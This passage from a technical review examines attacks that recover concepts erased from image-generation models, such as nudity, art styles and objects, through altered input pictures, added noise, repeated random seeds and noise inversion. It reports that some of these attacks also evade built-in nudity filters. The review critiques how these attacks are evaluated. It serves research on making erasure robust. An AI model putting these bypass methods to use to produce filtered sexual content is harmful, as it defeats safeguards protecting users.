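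ESD-u itself gave limited protection. At high adapter weights, altered pictures still produced nudity close to 80% of the time. When Chen and colleagues fed ESD-u a concept vector from Ring-A-Bell without turning it into words, the rate was 35.4%. The adapter adds its own cross-attention weights, which ESD-u never edited. As with ReFlux, some of the nudity may therefore come from the added weights and not from the erased model.

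### Harmless prompts in inpainting models

PReMA attacks applications that edit pictures with a fixed prompt, such as one that recolours clothes. It adjusts the input picture until the model's output resembles the attacker's chosen target. Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, present it as the first attack to manipulate the output through the input image alone, but Chen and colleagues' attack appeared six months earlier. PReMA is more demanding than that attack because the attacker needs the full model to calculate the changes.

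Wang and colleagues used 50 source pictures and 20 harmless prompts. They tested inpainting versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 and of Kandinsky 2.1 and 2.2, another family of image generators. They checked the output with Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter and Q16, a detector for a broader range of inappropriate content.

| Target content | Detector | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.2 |
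|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Built-in filter | 80% | 74% | 60% | 50% |
| Sexual | Q16 | 48% | 54% | 28% | 24% |
| Disturbing | Built-in filter | 48% | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Disturbing | Q16 | 78% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues average the two detectors' rates, which gives 64% for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The separate rates are more useful because the built-in filter checks only for sexual concepts. When it flags 34% to 48% of the "disturbing" pictures, either those pictures also contain nudity or the filter is wrong.

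Wang and colleagues give no rates for unaltered source pictures, which would help in interpreting one of their results. Pictures designed to attack Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 61% on Kandinsky 2.2, while pictures designed for Kandinsky 2.2 itself reached only 40%, although an attack normally works best on the model it was built for. The attack on Kandinsky may have been poorly tuned, or the detectors may respond to something in the pictures that has little to do with the target. Pictures designed for Kandinsky 2.2 averaged only 11% to 17% on the other three models.

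The strongest evidence comes from a test with the built-in filter switched on, in which six people judged the results. Harmful pictures that passed the filter made up 12% of all pictures for sexual content and 42% for disturbing content. When Wang and colleagues also optimised the input picture to evade the filter, these shares rose to 74% and 88%. PReMA can therefore defeat an image filter that the attacker can inspect, while using a harmless prompt.

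Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a suitable input can produce any desired output, whatever the prompt, but the argument fails for the model they use. That model has a single cross-attention layer, and they fix the prompt and solve for the latent. The layer's output is an average of the words' values, with positive weights that add up to 1, so if every word stands for water, no latent can make the layer produce canopy. The attack works on real models because their other layers carry information from the input picture without going through the words.

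### RECALL and the need for a baseline

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RECALL, an attack on concept erasure that combines an ordinary prompt with an altered picture in image-to-image generation. RECALL adjusts a noisy picture until the erased model's noise predictions for it resemble its predictions for a reference picture of the concept. The attacker needs the erased model's weights and one reference picture. Because the prompt still names the concept, a prompt filter could block it.

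Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 prompts for each harmless concept. The table shows success rates judged by classifiers and averaged across the ten erased models. The learned vectors come from Pham and colleagues' method.

| Input | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 59.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Reference picture only | 0.0% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
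| Prompt and reference picture | 37.2% | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| Prompt with a learned vector | 77.2% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 97.2% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| RECALL | 97.4% | 73.4% | 97.0% |

The unaltered reference picture alone reached 83.2% for parachutes, compared with 97.0% for RECALL, apparently its strongest result. A model that starts from a picture of a parachute can return a parachute by keeping much of that picture, even if it can no longer generate one from scratch. For Van Gogh's style, ordinary prompts already succeeded 59.6% of the time, and RECALL's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk was one picture in 500.

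The church is the most informative case because RECALL reached 73.4% even though neither the prompt nor the reference picture did well, separately or together. Its success ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the erasure method. Liu and colleagues also found that RECALL's pictures varied about as much as those made from text alone, and much more than those made from the reference picture alone. This suggests that the erased models were using information they retained about the concepts, and not just copying the reference picture.

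## Added noise, half-finished images and random seeds

An erased model that draws a parachute after a long search for the right vector has probably kept something of the concept. Lu and colleagues also tested whether concepts would return without a search. Using the ordinary prompt, they added noise at each denoising step, had an unedited model start the image, or had the erased model fill in a missing part of one. Concepts often returned, but not always because of these changes, since an erased model may occasionally draw the concept without them if it generates enough images.

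### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Researchers usually judge whether a concept has been erased from a diffusion model by looking at the pictures it generates. These pictures can't show whether the model has lost the concept or has only been steered away from it. In either case, a prompt for a dog could produce a coherent picture without a dog, because diffusion models turn even a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk" into a coherent picture, as Lu and colleagues point out.

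Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what concept erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept is still in the weights, but the prompt no longer leads to it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer generate it. In their published abstract, they describe the difference in terms of unconditional likelihood, the chance that the model produces the concept without a prompt asking for it.

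Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures made with no prompt contains a parachute, and that the prompt "parachute" raises this to 98%. Avoidance would stop the prompt from raising the rate but leave the unprompted rate unchanged, while destruction would push the unprompted rate towards zero, leaving little for the prompt to amplify. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) similarly distinguishes irreversible erasure from dormancy, in which a concept might return after a change of prompt or a small adjustment of the weights.

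The two models of erasure predict different replacements for the erased concept. After destruction, the prompt should produce the closest thing the diffusion model can still draw, so the replacement should be much the same each time. The pictures should vary more after avoidance, because the prompt gives little direction. Lu and colleagues erased concepts at increasing strengths and used CLIP to measure how far the pictures moved from the originals. With Gradient Ascent and Task Vector, the pictures moved steadily away and often settled on one replacement, while ESD-x and ESD-u gave varied pictures. This fits the predictions, but Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, so the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which kind of erasure took place.

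### Adding noise at every step

The noise probe adds fresh randomness to DDIM's denoising steps, which normally have none. In the earlier worked example, one number in the latent was 1.0, the network predicted noise of 0.5, and the next value was 1.1. With $\sigma_t=0.48$ instead of zero, the same update gives

$$0.8\times1.0+0.36\times0.5+0.48\,\epsilon_t=0.98+0.48\,\epsilon_t$$

About two thirds of the time, the result lies between 0.50 and 1.46. One starting noise can therefore lead to many different pictures.

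The added noise could revive an erased concept if the model steers away from that concept only weakly. It might randomly move the latent to a point where the network detects the beginnings of a canopy and develops them. Ordinary random samplers already add noise, but they reduce the predicted-noise term to compensate (from 0.6 to 0.36 in the example), so the total stays on schedule. Lu and colleagues add more noise than this reduction offsets, which leaves the latent somewhat noisier than the network is trained to handle at that step. Bau, Hegde and Cohen, three of the same researchers, call the method the Noising Attack in another paper.

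The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. Lu and colleagues tested ordinary random samplers on only three of the erased models. The middle column gives the better of two nearly identical results.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary random sampler | Noise probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
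| RECE | 4.0% | – | 13.0% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | – | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | – | 2.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | – | 1.1% |

For UCE, most of the increase appears with an ordinary random sampler, and the extra noise adds only 3.6 percentage points. It adds more for ESD-x (10.1 points) and ESD-u (13.9 points).

However, Lu and colleagues used the noise probe to make 24 pictures per prompt at different noise strengths, then ran the classifier only on the one CLIP scored as most similar to the concept. They don't say whether the ordinary samplers also had 24 tries. If the samplers had fewer, some of the remaining gap comes from the number of tries. The CLIP scores can't settle this, because the noise probe's scores in the sampler comparison match the learned vectors' scores from another experiment, apparently through a copying error.

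Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the erased model still responds to partly formed parachutes, which is what the probe should test. It also assumes that the chance is zero without added noise, although their own ordinary prompts brought concepts back up to 4.4% of the time. Even if both assumptions held, the proof would show only that the chance is above zero, and it could still be as small as one in a billion.

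### Finishing another model's picture

In the completion probe, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest from the resulting latent. That latent is still very noisy, but the early steps largely determine an image's composition. The erased model therefore starts from the rough composition of a parachute image and has to complete it.

The inpainting probe gives the erased model far more visual context. Lu and colleagues took a finished picture of the concept, blanked out a square in the middle, and had the model fill it in. The table gives recognition rates for both probes. The last column gives the CLIP score for how closely the filled square alone matches the concept's name.

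| Erasure method | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting, whole picture | Inpainting, CLIP score of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 63.8% | 22.7 |
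| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 61.7% | 24.8 |

When the unedited model ran the first five steps, the UCE model's rate of producing a parachute rose from 4.4% to 42.7%, more than half the unedited model's rate when it runs every step. Some of this increase must come from those five steps. But the model after gradient ascent started from the same kind of latent and produced a parachute only 1.1% of the time, so five steps from the unedited model aren't sufficient by themselves. The UCE model must have contributed much of the rest.

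Gradient ascent is an imperfect control because it trains the model to do badly on the concept. The resulting model may spoil a parachute that another model has begun, whereas a model that had never learned about parachutes might just continue the shapes it was given. A model trained from scratch without the concept would be a better control. Pham and colleagues used such models for handwritten digits, but nobody has used them for the completion probe.

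STEREO's result is harder to interpret. Its rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model runs ten steps instead of five. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that STEREO, which had resisted the search-based attacks, still holds traces of the concept. That may be right, but the only change was that the unedited model generated more of the image. If it ran all 50 steps, every method would score 78.0%. The five-step results are therefore better evidence about the erased models, and in those, STEREO looks similar to Task Vector.

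Completion is useful only as a probe. It makes little sense as an attack, because anyone who has the unedited model can use that model to finish the picture.

The inpainting rates depend even more on what the model receives. The blank square covers about 19% of the picture, and the classifier also receives the other 81%. Recognition is above 60% for every method, including gradient ascent, which almost never produces the object from a prompt. A church is still recognizable when part of its front wall is missing. Lu and colleagues could have measured how much the surroundings contribute by classifying the pictures with the square left blank or filled with plain wall.

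Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP scores on the square alone, to keep the surroundings from inflating them. These scores separate the methods a little better, but they don't show that a model retains the concept. Lu and colleagues were struck that Task Vector, which resists learned vectors, filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. But the rest of the painting was in the input, and a model can extend the surrounding blue swirls into a gap even if it hasn't retained Van Gogh's style. The scores also rank ESD-u below gradient ascent, the reverse of the completion probe's ranking.

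Lu and colleagues added one more probe for the published version of the paper. A small classifier, trained on latents, estimates at each step whether the picture is turning into the erased concept, and the program nudges the latent in the direction that raises the estimate. It revealed traces of concepts in models that had withstood other probes. Here too the help comes from outside, because the classifier has learned what a parachute's latent looks like and passes that on. (It also needs training, unlike the other probes.)

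Lu and colleagues conclude from all the probes that most existing erasure methods steer models away from a concept but leave the underlying knowledge in place. The five-step completion results support this well for UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The claim that gradient ascent destroys the concept is less secure because it rests on probes failing, and another probe might succeed. Lu and colleagues say the division between these two kinds of erasure is not absolute, since Task Vector and STEREO look thorough on some tests but not on others.

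### Erased concepts under ordinary seeds

All these probes interfere with image generation. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) instead gave models with an erased concept the same prompts with different random seeds and counted how often the concept came back. They used whatever starting noise each seed produced, whereas Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used inversion to find starting noise that reproduces an erased concept.

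The main test used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased and 200 prompts for nude images. Each prompt ran once with its benchmark's fixed seed, giving 200 pictures per model, and then with 20 random seeds, giving 4,000 more. The Open-NSFW2 detector classified the pictures. The last column covers only prompts that passed with the fixed seed and shows how often they failed with other seeds.

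| Erasure method | Fixed seed | Twenty seeds | Twenty seeds, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

ACE (not the same as AC) erases the concept from the model's predictions both with and without a prompt. This should bring it closer to what Lu and colleagues call destruction, and it has one of the lowest rates in the last column. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the concept. It left the least nudity, but its pictures also matched harmless prompts worst.

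Komaei Koma and colleagues call the pattern "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that tests with one seed create an illusion of safety. The table supports this warning for individual prompts, since a prompt that passes once may well fail later, and one image is not enough to call it safe. But the average failure rate over 200 prompts hardly depends on the number of seeds, so a benchmark with one seed per prompt gives a fair estimate of how often the model fails overall. For ESD, the single-seed rate is even slightly higher than the rate with more seeds, at 14.0% against 12.75%.

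Komaei Koma and colleagues give a range for concepts returning that goes up to 55%, and this will probably be the most quoted figure. It comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had erased very little, since it left nudity in 81% of the pictures. ESD's 7% is a better example of a concept that only seems to have been erased.

The risk of failure also depends on the prompt. ESD's overall rate of 12.75% and its 7% rate for prompts that had passed imply that the prompts that failed the first time failed about half the time with other seeds, which makes them about seven times as risky as the rest. The seed still determines the result of each try. A user who makes 20 pictures from one of the safer prompts has a 77% chance of seeing at least one failure if those prompts are equally risky, and a lower chance if the risk is concentrated in a few of them. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report failure rates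 for individual prompts.

The measured level of failure also depends on who or what judges the pictures. Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the count with another detector, NudeNet. They also asked five people to label 2,000 pictures per model, generated from 100 of the prompts. The table includes the versions trained with their proposed fix.

| Erased model | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | Human annotators |
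|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |
| ESD with the fix | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ACE with the fix | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| EAP with the fix | 6.9% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Receler with the fix | 2.6% | 8.2% | 21.8% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the human judgments closely match the automatic ones. They agree that the fix helps, but people found nudity in about twice as many of ESD's pictures as Open-NSFW2 did, and more than four times as many as NudeNet. (The ACE row needs some caution. People counted 491 failures in 2,000 pictures, exactly the number Open-NSFW2 found in 4,000, which may be a copying mistake.)

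### Training on the seeds that fail

Many erasure methods, including ESD, train on images the model generates from random starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that most of this noise is wasted. Once the erasure begins to work, few starting points still lead to the concept, so most of the limited training steps go to ones that are already safe. Training for longer isn't a good answer, because every step risks damaging the rest of the model.

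Their fix, adaptive noise sampling, directs the training at the starting points that still fail. At each training step, the model generates a batch of pictures from different starting noise, and a classifier gives each one a score $a_i$ for how confident it is that the concept is present. The weight of each picture in the training is

$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\hat Z+\gamma}$$

where $\hat Z$ is the average score in the batch and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when the concept has almost gone. If four pictures of a lake score 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for containing a parachute, the average is 0.3 and the weights are about 3, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The picture that clearly shows a parachute dominates the update, and the one without a parachute has no effect. In practice, Komaei Koma and colleagues generate 20 pictures and train on the four with the highest weights.

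The fix reduced the share of previously passing prompts that failed from 7% to 2% for ESD, from 4% to 0.5% for ACE, from 25% to 10% for EAP and from 12% to 6% for Receler. NudeNet guided the training and Open-NSFW2 scored the results, so the models can't simply have learned to fool the classifier that scored them. The human counts in the table also fell, although by only a third for Receler.

The fix also made the models harder to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD dropped from 76.4% to 23.3%, while Ring-A-Bell's dropped only from 45.7% to 35.6%. So the starting points that fail by chance seem related to the weaknesses that at least one attack exploits.

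The fix did little to improve the erasure of everyday objects, which was already nearly complete. The recognition rate for the erased object fell from 1.2% to 1.0% for ESD but rose slightly for the other three methods, for example from 0.0% to 1.1% for EAP. The fix did improve the drawing of other objects, most clearly for Receler, where their recognition rate rose from 72.5% to 79.9%.

Newer models benefit less. On Flux.1, the unerased model produced nudity in 38.9% of the pictures, EraseAnything reduced this to 25.1%, and adding the fix reduced it to 17.6%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the fix lowered the rate from 31.1% to 23.5% with another erasure method. Training takes longer, about seven and a half hours instead of four and a half for ESD, but a developer does it only once. The fix can't help UCE or MACE, since neither has the kind of training loop it modifies. As Komaei Koma and colleagues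 acknowledge, no finite number of seeds can rule out a rare one that still works.

### Twenty-four ordinary tries

If erased concepts return under ordinary seeds, a probe that keeps the best of 24 pictures is more likely to recover the concept than a single picture is, even if the added noise has no effect. A fair comparison would generate 24 ordinary pictures from different seeds and again use CLIP to pick the one closest to the concept. Lu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but data from Komaei Koma and colleagues allow an estimate.

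They generated 500 pictures of each erased object with different seeds, using models edited with UCE, ESD and other methods. If one picture has a chance $q$ of showing the object, the formula used for EvilPrompt puts the chance that at least one of 24 pictures shows it at $1-(1-q)^{24}$. The formula overstates this chance much less here than it did for EvilPrompt, because each object has its own $q$.

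| Erased object | UCE, one picture | UCE, at least one of 24 | ESD, one picture | ESD, at least one of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 14.8% | 97.9% | 1.2% | 25.2% |
| Church | 8.4% | 87.8% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Parachute | 1.4% | 28.7% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Golf ball | 0.8% | 17.5% | 2.2% | 41.4% |
| English springer | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chain saw | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 35.3% |
| Gas pump | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 38.4% |
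| French horn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 28.7% |
| Cassette player | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 2.6% | 23.7% | 1.2% | 22.5% |

For UCE, the estimate for 24 ordinary tries is 23.7% and the noise probe reached 21.9%, so the added noise may have contributed nothing. For ESD, the estimate is 22.5%, below the probe's 27.7% (ESD-u) and 30.7% (ESD-x), so noise may have helped there, though much less than it appears to when the probe is compared with a single ordinary picture.

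The estimate could be too high or too low. CLIP might not select the one picture in which the classifier would have recognised the object, which would lower the rate for ordinary tries. But no success in 500 pictures is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, which would give 13% over 24 tries. The two groups also trained their own erased models, and their lists of ten objects differ by one (Lu and colleagues used an airliner instead of the gas pump).

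By the same arithmetic, STEREO's rise from 0.0% to 1.1% is uninformative. A model that draws the object about once in 2,200 pictures would score 0.0% with one try and 1.1% with 24.

Repeated tries also cast doubt on the noise probe's most striking example, in which it brought back a church after a learned vector and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed. The preprint presents this as a result for gradient ascent and STEREO, but on their project page Lu and colleagues say the probe recovers churches particularly after UCE and ESD. After UCE, a set of 24 ordinary pictures would include at least one church about 88% of the time.

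None of this shows that the erasure methods work. If the added noise does nothing, the UCE model drew churches and garbage trucks from an ordinary prompt and an ordinary seed, so it has not lost those concepts. The control casts more doubt on Lu and colleagues' probe than on their conclusion about UCE.

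## Starting noise that reproduces an erased concept

Komaei Koma and colleagues drew random seeds and counted how often an erased concept came back. Inversion instead starts from a finished picture, such as one of a parachute, and works backwards to starting noise that would produce it. Researchers have used it to make erased models reproduce concepts that almost no prompt attack could bring back. In 2026, however, the developers of one inversion method found that it also worked on an untrained network with random weights. Reproducing a picture of a parachute is therefore not enough to show that a model retains information about what parachutes look like.

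### Tracing a picture back to its noise

DDIM turns each starting noise into exactly one picture, so it should be possible to run the steps in reverse and recover the noise from a picture. People mostly do this to edit photographs. *EasyInv* (2024) explains that once they have the noise behind a photograph, they can regenerate the photograph from it and control what changes.

Rearranging the DDIM update gives the step from one latent to the next noisier one:

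$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the two noise levels. In the earlier worked example, one number in the latent went from 1.0 to 1.1 when the network predicted noise of 0.5. There $a_t$ is 0.75 and $b_t$ is 0.35, so the reverse step returns the original value, $0.75\times1.1+0.35\times0.5=1.0$.

Because $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, the program needs the network's prediction at 1.0 to get back to 1.0, but 1.0 is the value it has to compute. Standard inversion uses the prediction at 1.1 instead. If that prediction is 0.55, the result is 1.0175. The next step starts from this slightly wrong value and adds its own error, and after 50 steps the noise can be wrong enough to produce a blurred Van Gogh without the brushstrokes. According to *TF-ICON* (2023), the prompt can increase the error, because any information in it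 may push the backward path away from the forward one.

More careful methods correct each step before taking the next. If the network always predicts half the latent's value, putting 1.0175 back into the right-hand side gives 1.003, and repeating this gives 1.0005, which is very close to 1.0.

The recovered noise isn't quite like random noise. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) shows that noise recovered from sketches is noticeably biased and produces sketch-like pictures of cats even when the prompt specifies a photo. So the noise can carry much of the original picture into the model.

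### How ordinary the noise is

In a paper posted in December 2024, Rusanovsky and colleagues set a strict standard for erasure, under which no probable starting noise should lead to a good picture of the erased concept. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six were mentioned earlier (ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, AC, SalUn and AdvUnlearn). The others were EraseDiff and Scissorhands, which are general unlearning methods for neural networks, and SPM, which adds a small adapter. The erased concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, though not every method was available for every concept.

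For each picture of a concept, they ran inversion on the erased model, using the picture's caption as the prompt. They then let the same model denoise the result and compared the copy with the original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the average pixel error in decibels and is higher for closer copies. At 25 dB, the typical error is about 14 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and at 34 dB it is about 5.

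Every combination of method and concept averaged above 25 dB, from about 27 dB for Van Gogh's style to 34 dB for nudity. Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to texture, since brushstrokes are harder to copy than smooth surfaces. The unedited model did no better than the erased ones. For tench, it and all seven erased models scored 31.4 dB. These results suggest that the main limit on copying accuracy is the conversion of the picture into a latent and back, and that erasure had no measurable effect on it.

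A copy alone doesn't meet their definition of remembering, because the noise also has to be probable. They measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which for a latent of $D=16{,}384$ numbers is

$$-\ln p(z)=\tfrac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi+\tfrac12\|z\|^2$$

where $\|z\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the numbers. Lower values mean more probable noise, and ordinary random noise scores about 23,250.

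They then compared two sets of pictures, the erased set $E$, which shows the concept, and a reference set $R$ of everyday photographs without it. Their relative distance is

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ stands for truly random noise. EMD is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to shift one set of scores to turn it into another. A value near 1 means that the noise behind parachutes is about as ordinary as the noise behind everyday photographs. A high value is what a developer hopes for, and in an invented example of successful forgetting, the value is 43.

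The highest value for any real model was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, though the detailed results give 2.43. Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that even in this best case the erased concept overlapped with ordinary pictures. Their supplement further weakens the case for erasure, because the unedited model scores 2.17 on the same parachutes. Most of the 2.49 therefore comes from parachute pictures being a little unusual, perhaps because they show so much sky, rather than from erasure.

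The number also makes the difference sound larger than it is, because the measure seems to use squared distances. In the accompanying illustration, random noise averages 23,200, the reference set 24,900 and the erased set 25,900, so the erased set is 1.6 times as far from random noise as the reference set. Squaring 1.6 gives about 2.5. The invented example with 43 fits the same pattern.

Values below 1 should also be compared with the unedited model's. Rusanovsky and colleagues took such values as a sign that a model had forgotten the word but not the concept. On tench, the model edited with ESD scored 0.42, but the unedited model scored 0.52, so the low value mostly reflects the tench pictures.

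### Probable noise that nobody draws

The word "probable" can mislead here, because this measure depends only on the length of the latent. The clean latent of a parachute picture, stretched to the length of random noise, would score the same as random noise, although it is plainly not random. Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that a latent of zeros scores better than any random noise but gives a poor picture, so they compare sets of pictures instead of using the score directly.

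A good score also doesn't mean that users are likely to encounter the noise. Any sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is as probable as any other, but nobody will ever toss one chosen in advance. An ordinary user's chance of getting a parachute depends on the share of all starting noises that lead to one, which inversion can't measure.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found 1,000 clearly different starting noises that all reproduced one picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model. To get each one, they took an unrelated photograph, adjusted its clean latent until the decoder turned it into the garbage truck, and then ran inversion on that latent. The variety therefore comes from the decoder, which turns many different latents into nearly the same picture. ESD doesn't change the decoder, so this variety is weak evidence about what ESD did to the denoising network. The copies were also worse in the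 main version of the test, at about 23 dB for churches and Van Gogh's style. Since 1,000 is a tiny fraction of all possible starting noises, the suggestion that full erasure "may be intractable" needs more support.

One of their own tests hinted that inversion might be too powerful for the task. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and ran inversion on the scrambled picture in a model with churches erased. The model reproduced it, though only at 15 dB and from slightly less probable noise. They acknowledged that inversion might seem too powerful, but argued that the worse scores showed their analysis still worked.

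### Inversion with an empty prompt

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the caption with an empty prompt. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to certain words, and an empty prompt contains none of them. It also switches off guidance, because the predictions with and without the prompt no longer differ. TINA corrects each backward step until the two sides of the inversion equation match, much as 1.0175 became 1.0 in the example.

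They tested it on twelve erasure methods, each only on concepts that method was meant to erase. The table shows some of the results. The learned vectors come from Pham and colleagues' method, and the column for prompt attacks shows the best of those tested.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | Best prompt attack | Learned vector | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 76.1% | 74.7% | 82.4% |
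| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Nudity | SalUn | 15.5% | 2.8% | 71.1% |
| Nudity | STEREO | 25.4% | 16.9% | 81.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 32% | 8% | 70% |
| Van Gogh's style | AC | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 0% | 4% | 44% |
| Tench | ESD | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| Tench | Scissorhands | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Tench | STEREO | 2% | 2% | 72% |

TINA's lead is largest on the methods designed to resist attacks. On STEREO, it reached 81% for nudity, where no prompt attack got beyond about 25%, and 72% for tench, where none got beyond 2%. Prompt attacks did better only on Van Gogh's style after AC and SPM. (The learned vectors did badly on Van Gogh partly because they often produced portraits of the man instead of pictures in his style.)

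These columns compare different tasks, and TINA's is very likely easier. A prompt attack can add a few words, but the model must then generate a tench from whatever starting noise it is given. TINA is given a finished picture of a tench and can set all 16,384 numbers of the starting noise to reproduce it.

Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary inversion fails because erasure interferes with the caption's effect. For tench after ESD, inversion with a caption succeeded 30% of the time, TINA with too little correction 46%, and the full method 70%. But Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions, with a more accurate kind of inversion, and a classifier recognised the tench in 78% of their copies from the ESD model, the same share as in copies from the unedited model. The accuracy of the inversion therefore seems to matter more than the prompt. The results for *EasyInv*, a general-purpose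 method, also suggest this, since its success rate on tench with an empty prompt was only 24% to 34%.

Xiang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that TINA "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". As further evidence, they examined the internal activity of ESD models processing the recovered noise for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. The noise did not group by concept, but the internal activity formed four clearly separated clusters. However, each concept had been erased from a separate model, and four different networks could well produce four clusters whatever pictures they were processing. Running all the noise through one network would have settled this.

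### A network that knows nothing

The same group then tried inversion on a denoising network with random weights. This network was never trained on paintings or faces, so any recognisable copy is a false positive. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a classifier recognised the target in 50 copies of each kind.

| Method, on the random network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
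|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisier start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA produced Van Gogh's style 60% of the time from a random network that could not have contained it. The first paper had treated a lower rate, 44% on STEREO, as proof that a substantial part of the style survived.

For example, suppose an untrained network always predicts zero noise, which is a simplification of what a real one does. The reverse step then only shrinks the latent, so 1.1 becomes $0.75\times1.1=0.825$. Denoising divides by the same 0.75 and returns exactly 1.1. If this happens at every step, the "starting noise" is a scaled-down copy of the original latent, and generation reproduces the parachute exactly by scaling it back up, without any contribution from the network.

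Reconstruction is therefore weak evidence by itself. The procedure is given the target picture and only has to find starting noise that reproduces it. That noise can draw on information about parachutes that remains in the model, or it can store the picture itself, and the copy looks much the same in both cases.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' relative distance wouldn't reliably detect the second route. In an untrained network, the noise behind parachutes and the noise behind everyday photographs would both shrink, and the ratio of the two distances could stay near 1, which counts as remembering. The supplement includes a similar case. After EraseDiff had removed nudity, the squared distance from random noise was more than five times the unedited model's for the erased set and almost fourteen times for the reference set. The noise behind both sets had become much less ordinary, yet the relative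 distance was only 0.54.

### Checking the latent's energy

TINA+ adds a check aimed at the shrinking. Xiang and colleagues call the sum of squares $\|z_t\|^2$ the latent's energy. This is the same quantity that determines the likelihood in the earlier study, but TINA+ follows it along the path instead of measuring it only at the end. If someone mixes random noise into a clean latent $z_0$ in the usual way, the expected energy is

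$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

The first part is what remains of the picture and the second comes from the noise. The check expresses the gap between actual and expected energy in standard deviations:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where $v_t$ is the variance of the energy under random mixing.

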